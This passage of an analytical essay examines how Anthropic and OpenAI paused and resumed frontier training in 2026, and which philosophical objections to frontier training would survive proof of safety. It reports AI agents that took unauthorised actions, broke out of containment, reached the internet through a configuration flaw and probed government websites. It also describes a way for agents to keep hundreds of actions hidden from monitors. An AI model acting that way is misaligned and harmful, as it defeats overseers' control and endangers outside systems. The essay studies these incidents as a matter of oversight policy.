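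Anthropic then made three small updates by the end of May. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit. Every company has that freedom, and Anthropic adopted the 2023 rule to give some of it up. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. None of the changes Anthropic lists for these versions restores the old commitment.

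Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. One was that if a single developer paused to put safety measures in place, its less careful rivals would set the pace.

Another reason was that the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than Anthropic expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high, because knowing biology isn't the same as being able to make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

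Anthropic's remaining reasons involved governments. It had hoped they would act as the danger became clearer, but politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The safeguards for higher levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, on protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers. RAND called such protection "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies.

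### Were these good reasons?

The argument from competition is serious. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, it loses customers, researchers and influence, and the world may get an equally dangerous model a few months later from a company with worse safeguards. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. If it will pause only when its rivals do, their behaviour determines whether it halts and for how long, whatever the evidence about safety.

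Amodei has since conceded a point that weakens the argument a little. He calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which it adopts good practices and other companies copy them to compete for staff and customers. In a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that this "still works to some extent if you are not the leading company". So Anthropic would lose only some of its influence by falling behind.

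Ambiguous thresholds are a weaker reason to drop a pause. When Anthropic couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it assumed the model had and applied the stricter safeguards, and it could have kept doing so. The ambiguity mainly undermined its plan to persuade others, since a company that isn't sure its own model is dangerous will struggle to convince rivals or lawmakers that it is.

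Anthropic's reason about the higher levels probably best explains the change. Under the old rule, the company would have had to hold back a model that needed protection from the best state hackers until such protection became possible, which could take years. The policy would then have required a long halt just as the models became most dangerous. Anthropic rewrote it before reaching that point. The company says it could have kept the rule and defined the higher levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit. Openly weakening the rule is better than that, because outsiders can at least see the change.

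None of these reasons was that the danger had passed. Two weeks before it rewrote the policy and withdrew the pause, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research. But it added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of breaking its promises. Anthropic replies that it always meant the policy to be a "living document". Both descriptions are fair but incomplete. Nobody could have written good rules in 2023 for the models of 2026, so some revisions were bound to be sensible. But people make commitments in advance because they expect to be tempted to act otherwise later, and a commitment offers little protection against that temptation if whoever made it can revise it alone.

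### Four halts in 2026

Since the rewrite, the two companies have stopped some of their training at least four times, and each time the company itself decided when to start again.

| Halt | Trigger | Condition for resuming | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Agents under test reached outside systems, and a coming model looked dangerous at hacking | Stronger containment and monitoring, more evidence of alignment | Main pause lasted two weeks; largest run restarted on 28 August |
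| Anthropic, summer | Models under test took unauthorised actions | Real-time monitoring and stronger containment | Most of the training resumed |
| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited access to the internet | Confidence in additional safeguards | Training resumed after 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | No incident; a higher standard for security and alignment | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress | Due to end in January 2027 at the earliest |

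OpenAI described its summer halt in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). After its agents broke out in July, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of post-training, a model attempts tasks and an automated process strengthens the behavior that scores well. OpenAI continued other research but delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, while it trained smaller models to see how they behaved.

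On 7 August OpenAI also concluded that Astra, a model still in development, might have a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI's own if-then policy, the Preparedness Framework, required it to create stronger safeguards before Astra's development could resume, according to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026). OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence, before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold, even though the new monitoring alone uses computing power equal to roughly a fifth of what it monitors.

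This is the clearest case so far of a company keeping to a halt tied to a safety condition. However, OpenAI said it wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding" but did not say how much would be enough. It restarted the largest run ten days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that by then the company had put new safety and security requirements in place, though it was still holding back some smaller experiments. Outsiders can check that OpenAI stopped and restarted, but they have no agreed standard for judging whether it restarted too soon.

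In August Anthropic said that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had stopped training in some environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Anthropic said it had needed time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen containment. The two statements are compatible because stopping training in some environments is a much smaller step than pausing the most capable models altogether. Most of the training later resumed, according to Report's *Axios* (2026), an Azerbaijani news agency's summary of Axios' coverage.

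### Eleven days in September

OpenAI's second halt of the year began after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI said it had contained the incident. It stopped both training its most capable models and running them internally.

The public heard about this late. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, dates the decision to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing earlier incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI counts 11 days from the start of the pause to 1 October, when training resumed, which puts the start around 20 September. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, about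 three weeks after it happened.

OpenAI had promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". To test the new safeguards, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents succeeded several times, using previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws, blocked internet access and then resumed. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors.

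This test was much better than asking the models whether they would behave. If the agents had found no flaws, OpenAI would have learned little, because the agents might have been holding back. They did find flaws, which OpenAI could then repair. But each flaw they found also suggests that there are more, and "trivially" does not rule out a difficult route.

Earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, had reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring and found other weaknesses, including a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every such flaw that affected its working safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the reviewers had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October. By then training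 had been under way for three weeks. OpenAI still kept its word, because its exit condition required only that it be confident and had never included outside approval.

OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems appeared. It has mostly stopped after something went wrong, whereas Carlsmith, who also favours repeated restraint, wants developers to meet a standard before they go further.

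### Amodei's case for pacing

In September, Amodei proposed a more deliberate slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, OpenAI's July incident had convinced him that a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He thought every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

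He suggested three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it does what it says.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

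Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI later did the same. According to thezvi, neither has given evaluators quite the access it promised, partly because both companies have trade secrets to protect. If he is right, both have fallen slightly short even on the measure meant to verify other promises.

Amodei wrote that pacing means taking enough time to make each model safe, not halting training. He thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because people could learn little about dangerous AI from models that weak, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He also gave a reason for slowing down that doesn't depend on test results, which is that society should have a say in how people use AI and needs time to deliberate.

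Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Amodei seems to accept much of this. In his November essay, quoted by thezvi, he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

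That essay also contains his fullest statement on pausing. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks safe AI is possible. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to think safe AI was impossible. In his view, the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong, so he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

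This position is coherent, and it makes a halt conditional in principle. But only the worry about authoritarian states would disappear if every country stopped together. Thezvi wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would support a universal pause, and presumes he would not. Thezvi also finds that the essay doesn't explain why Amodei believes safe AI is possible, or how Anthropic would discover that it wasn't. Without that explanation, the promise to stop depends on Anthropic changing its mind, and nobody else can tell what evidence would lead it to do so.

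### Six weeks, or three days

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident prompted the delay. According to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, he said the company was holding itself to a higher safety standard and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

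Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects during the delay, on top of dozens who had already moved. It has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December 2026 that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

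Both could easily be right, because Amodei is describing what Anthropic gives up and the forecasters are describing how much later the danger arrives. Anthropic's competitors haven't stopped, and a delay to one training run leaves Anthropic's researchers free to work on algorithms and experiments, which use most of a developer's research computing. A halt by one company can therefore hurt that company a lot while hardly slowing the field. This supports what Anthropic said about rivals in February. But Anthropic delayed the run mainly to improve its safeguards, and the forecasters' figure doesn't measure whether the next model will be harder to steal or better aligned.

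In the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer asked how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened. Outsiders had not seen the original November date and may not see pre-training begin. The developer still thinks Anthropic moved something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share-sale prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors, but they don't seem to have been deterred. The shares rose almost 16% on the day of the essay, though index funds had to buy the stock that day in any case.

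### Asking for a law

Amodei now wants Congress to require some of what Anthropic does voluntarily, and more. His outline for legislation has five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks of a frontier model before they train it or use it internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test the models and audit the companies, and regulators can block training as well as release.
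3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
4. Speed limits prevent AI from fully taking over the development of its successors. Every company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one.
5. The government paces the frontier by blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

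The fifth principle is very close to the rule that Anthropic dropped in February. Amodei's position is consistent with version 3.0, which already distinguished between what Anthropic would do alone and what it thought everyone should do. For example, Anthropic will, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Under the fourth principle, the law would make everyone, including Anthropic, wait four to six times as long. Anthropic's 14-day wait also exempts safety and security work, and the company itself decides what counts as that and what counts as capabilities research.

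The companies' record gives some reason to prefer a law. They have kept to halts of days or weeks that their own engineers could end by fixing something, but Anthropic withdrew the one promise that might have stopped it for years. Two companies over three years are a small sample, and the short halts came at a time of unusual pressure, so a company might be less willing to stop without that pressure. After the July incident, for instance, more than 1,000 people in the technology industry signed a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown.

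A binding halt would not necessarily fail in the same way. Anthropic gave up its rule largely because it bound nobody else, and a law covering every American developer would remove that problem within the United States. Binding Chinese developers would require a treaty. A law also wouldn't make the thresholds any clearer, because a regulator would have the same inconclusive biology tests as Anthropic. However, the regulator could require a developer to wait until the results are clear.

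A government might also weaken the rule under pressure, since the United States competes with China much as Anthropic competes with OpenAI. But the government would have to amend a law or openly decline to enforce it, while Anthropic only had to publish a new version of its policy.

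## Which objections to frontier training would survive proof that it is safe?

Suppose a regulator makes a developer wait until its safety tests give a clear result, and the developer eventually proves that its next model will behave as intended during and after training. That would satisfy people who wanted a halt only because the model might turn against its developers. Others might still object because they think that humans should stay in charge, that the public should have a say, that some tasks should belong to humans, or that the model itself might suffer.

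Proof of alignment would leave plenty of room for harm, because a model can do exactly what its developers intend while putting millions of people out of work. Some of the remaining objections are therefore predictions, and further evidence could answer them too. Two tests help to sort them:

- The *research test* asks whether the objection would hold whatever researchers found out.
- The *training test* asks whether it counts against training a model, or only against certain uses of one.

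An objection that fails the research test may still be very good, but it supports only a conditional halt. An objection that fails the training test supports rules about how AI is used, such as a ban on AI judges, and those rules would let frontier training continue.

### The fern and General Motors

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, asks governments to prevent AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and intelligence at or above the level of top human experts. He calls this combination artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and his argument about control goes roughly like this:

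1. Competition, and AI's ability to improve itself, would soon turn AGI into superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence would act too fast, and in ways too complex, for any human to follow.
3. People can't control something they can't follow, however loyal it is.
4. People should keep control of their own civilisation.

The argument concludes that nobody should build AGI. Once somebody has proved alignment, the argument depends mostly on its third premise. Aguirre compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. The bylaws could require the company to do what the fern wants, but the company and the fern differ so much in speed and range of action that "control" doesn't apply.

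Even if General Motors did everything the fern wanted, the fern would decide very little, because the company makes thousands of decisions about which a fern has no wishes. Similarly, developers would have no intentions about most of a superintelligence's decisions, because they wouldn't understand the choices. A proof of alignment would show that the superintelligence never went against their intentions, but not that they were deciding much. Everyone outside the company developing it would be deciding even less.

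Aguirre's ban can end, although it sounds like a matter of principle. He describes how AGI could go well, with careful developers, agreement among many stakeholders and a barrier against superintelligence, but writes that this path isn't open to us "under present circumstances". He would let humanity consider more powerful systems once it had the scientific understanding and the governance to build them safely. He also hopes that some very different kind of AI might have mathematically provable safety properties. His ban therefore fails the research test, although he wants evidence about governments as well as models.

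Another of Aguirre's reasons is that a nuclear-armed state might attack a rival that was about to build superintelligence. The state would feel just as threatened whether or not the rival could control it. Proof of alignment could make this danger worse, because a superintelligence that reliably obeyed its owner would be a better weapon. The danger depends entirely on governments, and a treaty that both states trusted could remove it.

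He wants hard caps on the computation that developers use to train and run AI. He also thinks it is dangerous to build a system before deciding whether it is acceptable, because a developer that has spent a fortune on it will want to use it. But he wouldn't stop all frontier training. He favours what he calls Tool AI, which can be extremely capable as long as it doesn't combine all three properties at a high level. Developers could still train the world's best model for predicting how proteins fold, for example.

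### Losing influence when every system behaves

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a way for people to lose control without a superintelligence and without any AI disobeying its instructions. In short, their argument is this:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, partly because they depend on people's work and participation.
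2. Competition will push companies and governments to replace people with AI in almost every role.
3. As that dependence ends, people will lose their influence, and economies, governments and cultures will drift away from what people want.
4. Each of these systems will make the others worse, so none of them will correct the drift.
5. The loss will be permanent in practice.

Wages have made up about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Companies try to produce what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI does the work, that money goes elsewhere. A government might respond by taxing AI companies and giving the money to citizens. But it would then have less reason to listen to its citizens, because they would depend on it for income and it would no longer need revenue from them. Kulveit and his co-authors call this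 shifting the burden from the economy to the state.

Proof that each model is aligned would not answer this argument. On this view, people end up without influence even if the AIs used by companies and the tax office do what those institutions want.

Nearly all the premises are predictions, though, and any of them could be false. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technical progress continues uninterrupted while humans lose power. A society in that much trouble might stop funding data centres, or angry voters might make it stop.

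The first premise is hard to test because, as Kulveit and colleagues admit, nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need human labour. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, since many governments look after them rather well even though they no longer work. But pensioners vote, have paid taxes and have children who still work, so they don't show what would happen if nobody's labour was needed.

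*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) treats humans and AI as trading partners. As the AI comes to need humans less, its gains from trading with them fall to zero. Humans need land, food and energy, and the paper argues that an AI that wants the same resources can outbid them. This is its reply to the common objection that AI would make the world so rich that supporting humans would take only a small share of its resources. The paper grants that laws would protect humans if those laws still had force after humans lost their bargaining power.

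If developers could prove that their models do what they intend, they could design the models to obey the law, and governments could require developers to do so. The disagreement would then be about whether people could keep good laws in place. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they could, because companies that profit from replacing people would spend some of the profit on changing the laws.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence and permanently losing any realistic way to restore it. Dependence alone doesn't meet this definition, because people often hand decisions to doctors and central banks while keeping the power to take them back.

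Researchers can look for early signs of disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and of major company decisions, and how complicated laws become. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in the way people already use chatbots. It distinguishes deferring to an AI, which may do no harm, from acting in ways that don't fit one's own values. One reassuring study of this kind wouldn't refute the larger argument, which is about institutions, but ten years of reassuring results on all these measures would weaken it a lot. The argument therefore fails the research test, because research could answer it, though that research belongs more to economics and political science than to computer science.

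This objection also applies more directly to how AI is used than to training. The remedies in *Gradual Disempowerment* include human oversight of critical decisions, limits on the assets AI may own, and taxes on AI revenue. None of these halts training. But Kulveit and his co-authors expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a rule gives up, the more people gain by evading it. A supporter of a halt could conclude that not building the systems is easier than building them and then refusing to use them.

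That argument has some merit, but a halt might come too late. Existing models already do a good deal of skilled work, and companies are still finding new uses for them. If those models are enough to start the drift, it would continue even if no one trained new ones.

### Control as something valuable in itself

A person can also object to losing control even if everything else goes well. *Against Agents as an Approach to Aligned Transformative AI*, an EA Forum post by someone who strongly values autonomy, says that creating superintelligent agents, even aligned ones, would very probably be a kind of existential catastrophe.

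Research can't refute one part of this view. If it matters that people run their own lives, it still matters however healthy and rich a superintelligence could make them. The other part is a forecast that people couldn't run their own lives alongside such agents. Researchers might prove that wrong, for instance by designing agents that advise only when asked and hand back any decision on request. The author might not accept the proof, but the disagreement would then be about a fact.

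A stricter version doesn't depend on a forecast. Someone might hold that people shouldn't share the world with minds far superior to their own, even if those minds never interfered. No discovery could answer that objection. It passes both tests, since the objection is to the system's existence and training creates the system. But it is much harder to defend, because the control argument gets most of its force from what people would lose, and this version no longer appeals to any loss.

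### Nobody asked

The objection from consent needs only three premises:

1. Superintelligence would change everyone's life, including the lives of people who never used it, and nobody could undo the change.
2. Nobody may impose such a change, or a grave risk, on people who haven't agreed to it.
3. Hardly anyone has had a say.

Aguirre holds this view alongside his argument about control. He writes that nearly all of humanity is sidelined in the discussion, which he calls "deeply wrong", and that humanity as a whole should decide. He adds that if humanity lost control to AI, every government would lose control of its own country, so companies may be unintentionally helping to overthrow governments. The 2023 open letter and the petition *We Did Not Consent* made similar complaints.

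Proof of alignment would remove much of the risk, but a superintelligence would still greatly change people's lives. People often impose large changes on each other, and there was no world vote on the car or the internet. A defender of the argument can answer that countries could watch those technologies arrive, regulate them and sometimes refuse them, whereas nobody could reverse the arrival of a superintelligence. This answer is fair, but it makes the objection depend on the change being irreversible. If people could reliably switch the system off and return to their old lives, the demand for everyone's agreement beforehand would be much weaker.

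It is also unclear what would count as agreement. If everyone had to agree, superintelligence would never happen, because even one refusal per million people would mean about 8,000 refusals. The same rule would forbid a halt, which also affects everyone and which many people would reject. So consent has to mean something less than unanimity, such as a treaty that elected governments ratify after public debate. Then a majority can impose the change on a minority, as majorities do in other matters, and people who live under governments they didn't choose still have no real say.

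A public decision could end this halt without any new finding about AI, whatever the procedure. The argument passes the research test because no experiment can substitute for people's consent. Research would still influence the outcome, since voters would probably care a great deal about a proof of safety. Aguirre reports that large majorities want slower and more careful development, but those people were thinking of AI that nobody had shown to be safe, so we can't infer from their answers how they would vote after a proof.

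Voters who wanted the cures might also approve frontier training before anyone had made the technology safe, so anyone who cares about both safety and consent needs two separate conditions for ending a halt.

The best reason to hold the vote before training, rather than before release, is that a vote on a finished system wouldn't be free. The developer would have spent its money and would lobby for a return on it, rival states would be trying to steal the weights, and patients would know that a possible cure already existed. Voters could still say no, but it would be much harder. So although a model that stays inside a sealed data centre changes nobody's life, training it still requires consent if building it makes refusal unrealistic. That is plausible, but it is again a prediction.

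### Which goals should a powerful AI have?

Some people who want a moratorium also argue that nobody should build powerful AI until people know what goals to give it. An aligned AI does what its operators intend, they say, but nobody knows what its operators *ought* to intend. People have incompatible aims, and thousands of years of moral philosophy haven't settled which of them are right. Moral mistakes do limited damage while our tools are weak, but with a superintelligence, even a small one could shape the whole world permanently.

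Proof that a model is aligned would make this worry more pressing, because the model would carry out the mistaken goal perfectly. The worry also applies to training, since developers shape a model's goals during post-training. No technical result could answer it, though progress in philosophy could. Nobody has said how much progress would be enough, and a halt that lasts until philosophers agree on ethics would never end.

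A weaker condition for ending the halt makes more sense. People who disagree about ethics can still share a country because they agree on procedures such as elections and courts, and can reverse most of the resulting decisions. Similarly, if governments agreed on a fair way to choose an AI's goals and could change them later, they wouldn't need to know which goals are correct. But this works only if the AI stays correctable, and it replaces the problem of moral knowledge with problems of control and consent.

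A halt is also a choice made without knowing the right goals. Someone who is deeply unsure about ethics should also be unsure whether it is right to go without the technology. The argument depends on the further claim that waiting is easier to undo than building, which is usually true, though not for people who die in the meantime.

### Tasks that computers ought not to be given

In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, one of the earliest chatbots. It imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what people typed into questions. Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly its users became emotionally involved. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that computers should not be used for some kinds of work at all.

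*The Limits of Computation*, an article about Weizenbaum, quotes the central passage. He accepted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and thought they might sometimes even reach the "correct" ones. His point was that "they ought not be given such tasks". The argument behind this has roughly three premises:

1. Some decisions, such as sentencing a criminal or treating a disturbed patient, call for the judgment of someone who shares in human life.
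2. A computer can only calculate, so even when it reaches the right answer, it does so on a basis that no human should accept.
3. People are owed a decision that somebody will answer for, and nobody is responsible for what a machine says.

This argument passes the research test about as well as any could. Weizenbaum granted the accuracy in advance, so a study showing that AI judges make fewer mistakes than human ones would not weaken it. He was also willing to imagine a computer with some sense of itself. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes his view that, however intelligent machines become, "there are some acts of thought that ought to be attempted only by humans".

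The premise about responsibility is easier to answer. A law could require a named human judge to review an AI's reasoning and take responsibility for the sentence. The accused would then have somebody to challenge, provided the judge actually reviewed the reasoning. Weizenbaum's objection would still hold if she only signed what the machine produced.

But even if every premise is true, the conclusion is only about using computers in courtrooms and clinics. A model that could sentence a burglar can also translate a novel or look for bugs in software, and a government can keep it out of court without stopping anyone from training it. *The Limits of Computation* also reads Weizenbaum as setting a limit on how people deploy computers. Objections to letting a machine decide whom to kill in war are likewise about use, since an army could refuse to use a system for that purpose and still use it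 to plan deliveries.

Weizenbaum also objected to some research. In an earlier article that Downes summarises, he said scientists should refuse projects that ought to disgust any civilised person, such as coupling an animal's brain and visual system to a computer. He said they should also refuse projects that will clearly have irreversible side effects that nobody can entirely foresee, and gave automatic speech recognition as his example.

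Frontier training could easily fall under Weizenbaum's criterion about side effects. But that criterion is a precautionary rule unrelated to dignity, so better knowledge of the side effects could satisfy it. His example of speech recognition is also weak, since the technology has made surveillance cheaper but has also let many disabled people use a computer. Weizenbaum conceded that his judgments had moral force only for himself, so they are a poor basis for a law, though they can give a scientist a reason to resign.

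Some people think AI that did everything better than humans would threaten everyone's dignity by leaving us with no purpose, whatever tasks the law reserved for us. That would be a reason never to build it. But chess players kept playing after computers began to beat them, and dignity doesn't depend on being useful, since a person who is too ill to work has as much of it as anybody else. The more convincing worry is that people would have to give up work they value because their employers couldn't compete otherwise. This is a serious harm, but it comes from how companies use AI, which governments can regulate if they are willing to pay for it.

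### Could the model suffer?

The last objection concerns the systems themselves. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, called for a global moratorium until 2050 on all research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Metzinger is a German philosopher of mind. He argues as follows:

1. Nobody should risk increasing the amount of suffering in the world without very good reasons.
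2. Conscious AI could suffer on an enormous scale, and people might be unable to reverse it.
3. Nobody can calculate this risk, because we have no good theory of consciousness and no theory of suffering that applies to machines.
4. It is unethical to run an incalculable risk of this size.

Conscious machines could suffer on a large scale because they might one day far outnumber humans, while at most a few million researchers, regulators and others would be directly responsible for their existence. The machines might also suffer in ways that nobody recognises.

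Beckers, in *AAAI*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. He doesn't claim that AI can be superintelligent or that it can suffer, and he thinks both ideas are philosophically doubtful. His argument is for people who already believe both:

1. If an AI could be far more intelligent than any human, we have no reason to deny that it could also suffer far more than any human.
2. We can certainly avoid this suffering by not creating conscious AI. We can't be certain of avoiding extreme human suffering, whatever we do.
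3. It is worse to cause suffering than it is good to cause an equal amount of pleasure, and the gap grows as the amounts grow.
4. Suffering counts equally whether a human or an AI undergoes it.

Copying makes the problem worse, because if two identical AI systems are both in pain, there is twice as much pain as with one, even though together they are hardly more intelligent.

The third premise resembles the view that it is wrong to have children because every child will suffer somewhat. Beckers rejects that view, saying that most people's lives contain an acceptable amount of suffering and that no child could suffer on the scale he fears for AI. But by the same reasoning, if developers could show that their systems would almost always have lives worth living, the comparison with children would favour creating them. The remaining objection would be the small chance of something astronomically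 bad, to which Beckers gives great weight.

### What experts thought of a moratorium

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The respondents included digital minds researchers, AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. Their median estimates were a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle, a 20% chance that someone creates one by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050.

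The survey asked whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good or bad, leaving aside whether anyone could enforce it. On a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good), the median of the 65 answers was 5 and the mean 5.1. The most common answer was 6, and only 8 people called the moratorium bad.

This is mild support from a sympathetic group. The median is one step above 4, which meant unsure or indifferent, and Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. It also isn't support for a halt on frontier training, and nobody knew exactly what the moratorium would ban. Some participants liked it because they thought AI without consciousness could still bring the benefits, so little would be lost by delaying. Others liked it because it might force a wider slowdown and give people time to solve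 alignment.

Several of the arguments against a moratorium were familiar objections to a pause for safety, for example that computing power would build up and that there would be fewer chances to learn from early systems. Participants also worried that a temporary ban might become permanent, which would be a great loss if digital minds would have had good lives.

### Could evidence about consciousness lift the ban?

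Metzinger wants research on consciousness and suffering to refine his proposed moratorium, and the findings could end it before 2050 or extend it. He lists four conditions that any system must meet to suffer, including being conscious and having a conscious model of itself. If developers could reliably block any one of the four, their systems couldn't suffer. Research could therefore remove the grounds for his ban, as it could for a halt based on lack of evidence of safety, although the possible victims he is concerned with are machines.

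Beckers's ban is also conditional, but only barely, because he sets a risk threshold of zero, as Stop AI does. He says in a footnote that people could retract his conclusion if they found a method that was *certain* to avoid extreme suffering.

Getting the evidence would be very hard. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) says we have no reliable way to tell whether an AI is conscious. Asking it is not much use. A model has learned from what humans write about their feelings, so it could describe pain without having any, and a developer could train it to deny feelings it did have. Fernandez and colleagues think the worst outcome would be for society to believe that conscious systems feel nothing. They recommend that nobody intentionally build conscious AI, at least until people better understand its promises and dangers, and that researchers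 work on tests for consciousness in the meantime.

Metzinger admits that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might be the first to produce it. A researcher who wants to know which designs can feel pain may have to build one that does.

People also disagree about what the evidence would have to show. Some think only living things can be conscious, and they see no reason for a ban today. Some participants in Caviola and Saad's survey thought that having real goals or desires is enough to give a system interests, even if it feels nothing, so a negative test for consciousness wouldn't satisfy them. If tests showed that a system was conscious and perfectly content, Metzinger's objection would lapse, but someone could still think it wrong to create a mind in order to own it and put it to work. This objection could support a prohibition on principle, but only for systems that have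 minds, and granting those systems legal rights might answer it without stopping their creation.

This objection applies most directly to training, because the harm could happen during training itself. Metzinger warns that suffering could become commercially attractive if it made AI learn faster. Most experts in the survey expected only a small share of digital minds' good and bad experiences to occur before deployment, but some feared intense suffering in training. The objection also applies beyond training, because if today's models can suffer, a halt that leaves millions of copies running would not help them.

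Whether Metzinger's moratorium would cover frontier training depends on what counts as "knowingly" risking artificial consciousness. Anthropic has begun to assess the welfare of its models, so it could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk. A rival that had never looked into it might make that claim, and the ban would then fall hardest on the company that had tried to find out.

A proof of alignment wouldn't help the AI systems themselves much, and it might hurt them. Ordinary safety measures, such as monitoring a model, shutting it down and reshaping its preferences, might harm a system that could feel. But a system that already wanted what its developers wanted would need less coercion. Caviola and Saad asked whether work on AI safety and work on preventing the mistreatment of digital minds would mostly conflict or help each other. The median answer was 4 out of 7, the point for neutral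 or unsure.

### The people a ban would fail to help

All these objections face the same powerful reply. If the technology is safe and would cure diseases, a government that bans it is stopping others from helping the sick, not just declining to help them itself, and it owes the sick a reason strong enough to justify that. About 60 million people die each year. If a ban delayed cures by ten years, and those cures would have prevented a tenth of all deaths, 60 million people would die because of the ban. The delay and the fraction are invented, but a principle that couldn't justify deaths on this scale is a weak ground for a ban.

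Some people who want a long ban accept that making AI reliably safe would be better. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred look for ways to build support for a lasting international ban on frontier AI research, because they fear extinction. In a footnote they say that if alignment and control were reliable, they would be "much more desirable than a blanket ban". This is consistent with their case for a ban, which rests on safety.

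Aguirre's more direct answer is that AI tools could deliver most of what people want from AGI, including new medicine and faster science. If he is right, a ban on AGI would do the sick little harm. He may be right about many diseases, but nobody knows whether tools would be as quick, and a patient with five years to live can't wait fifteen years for a cure. If tools are slower, he has to argue that self-government is worth some lives. People have often thought so when the alternative was foreign rule, although they were usually choosing to risk their own lives.

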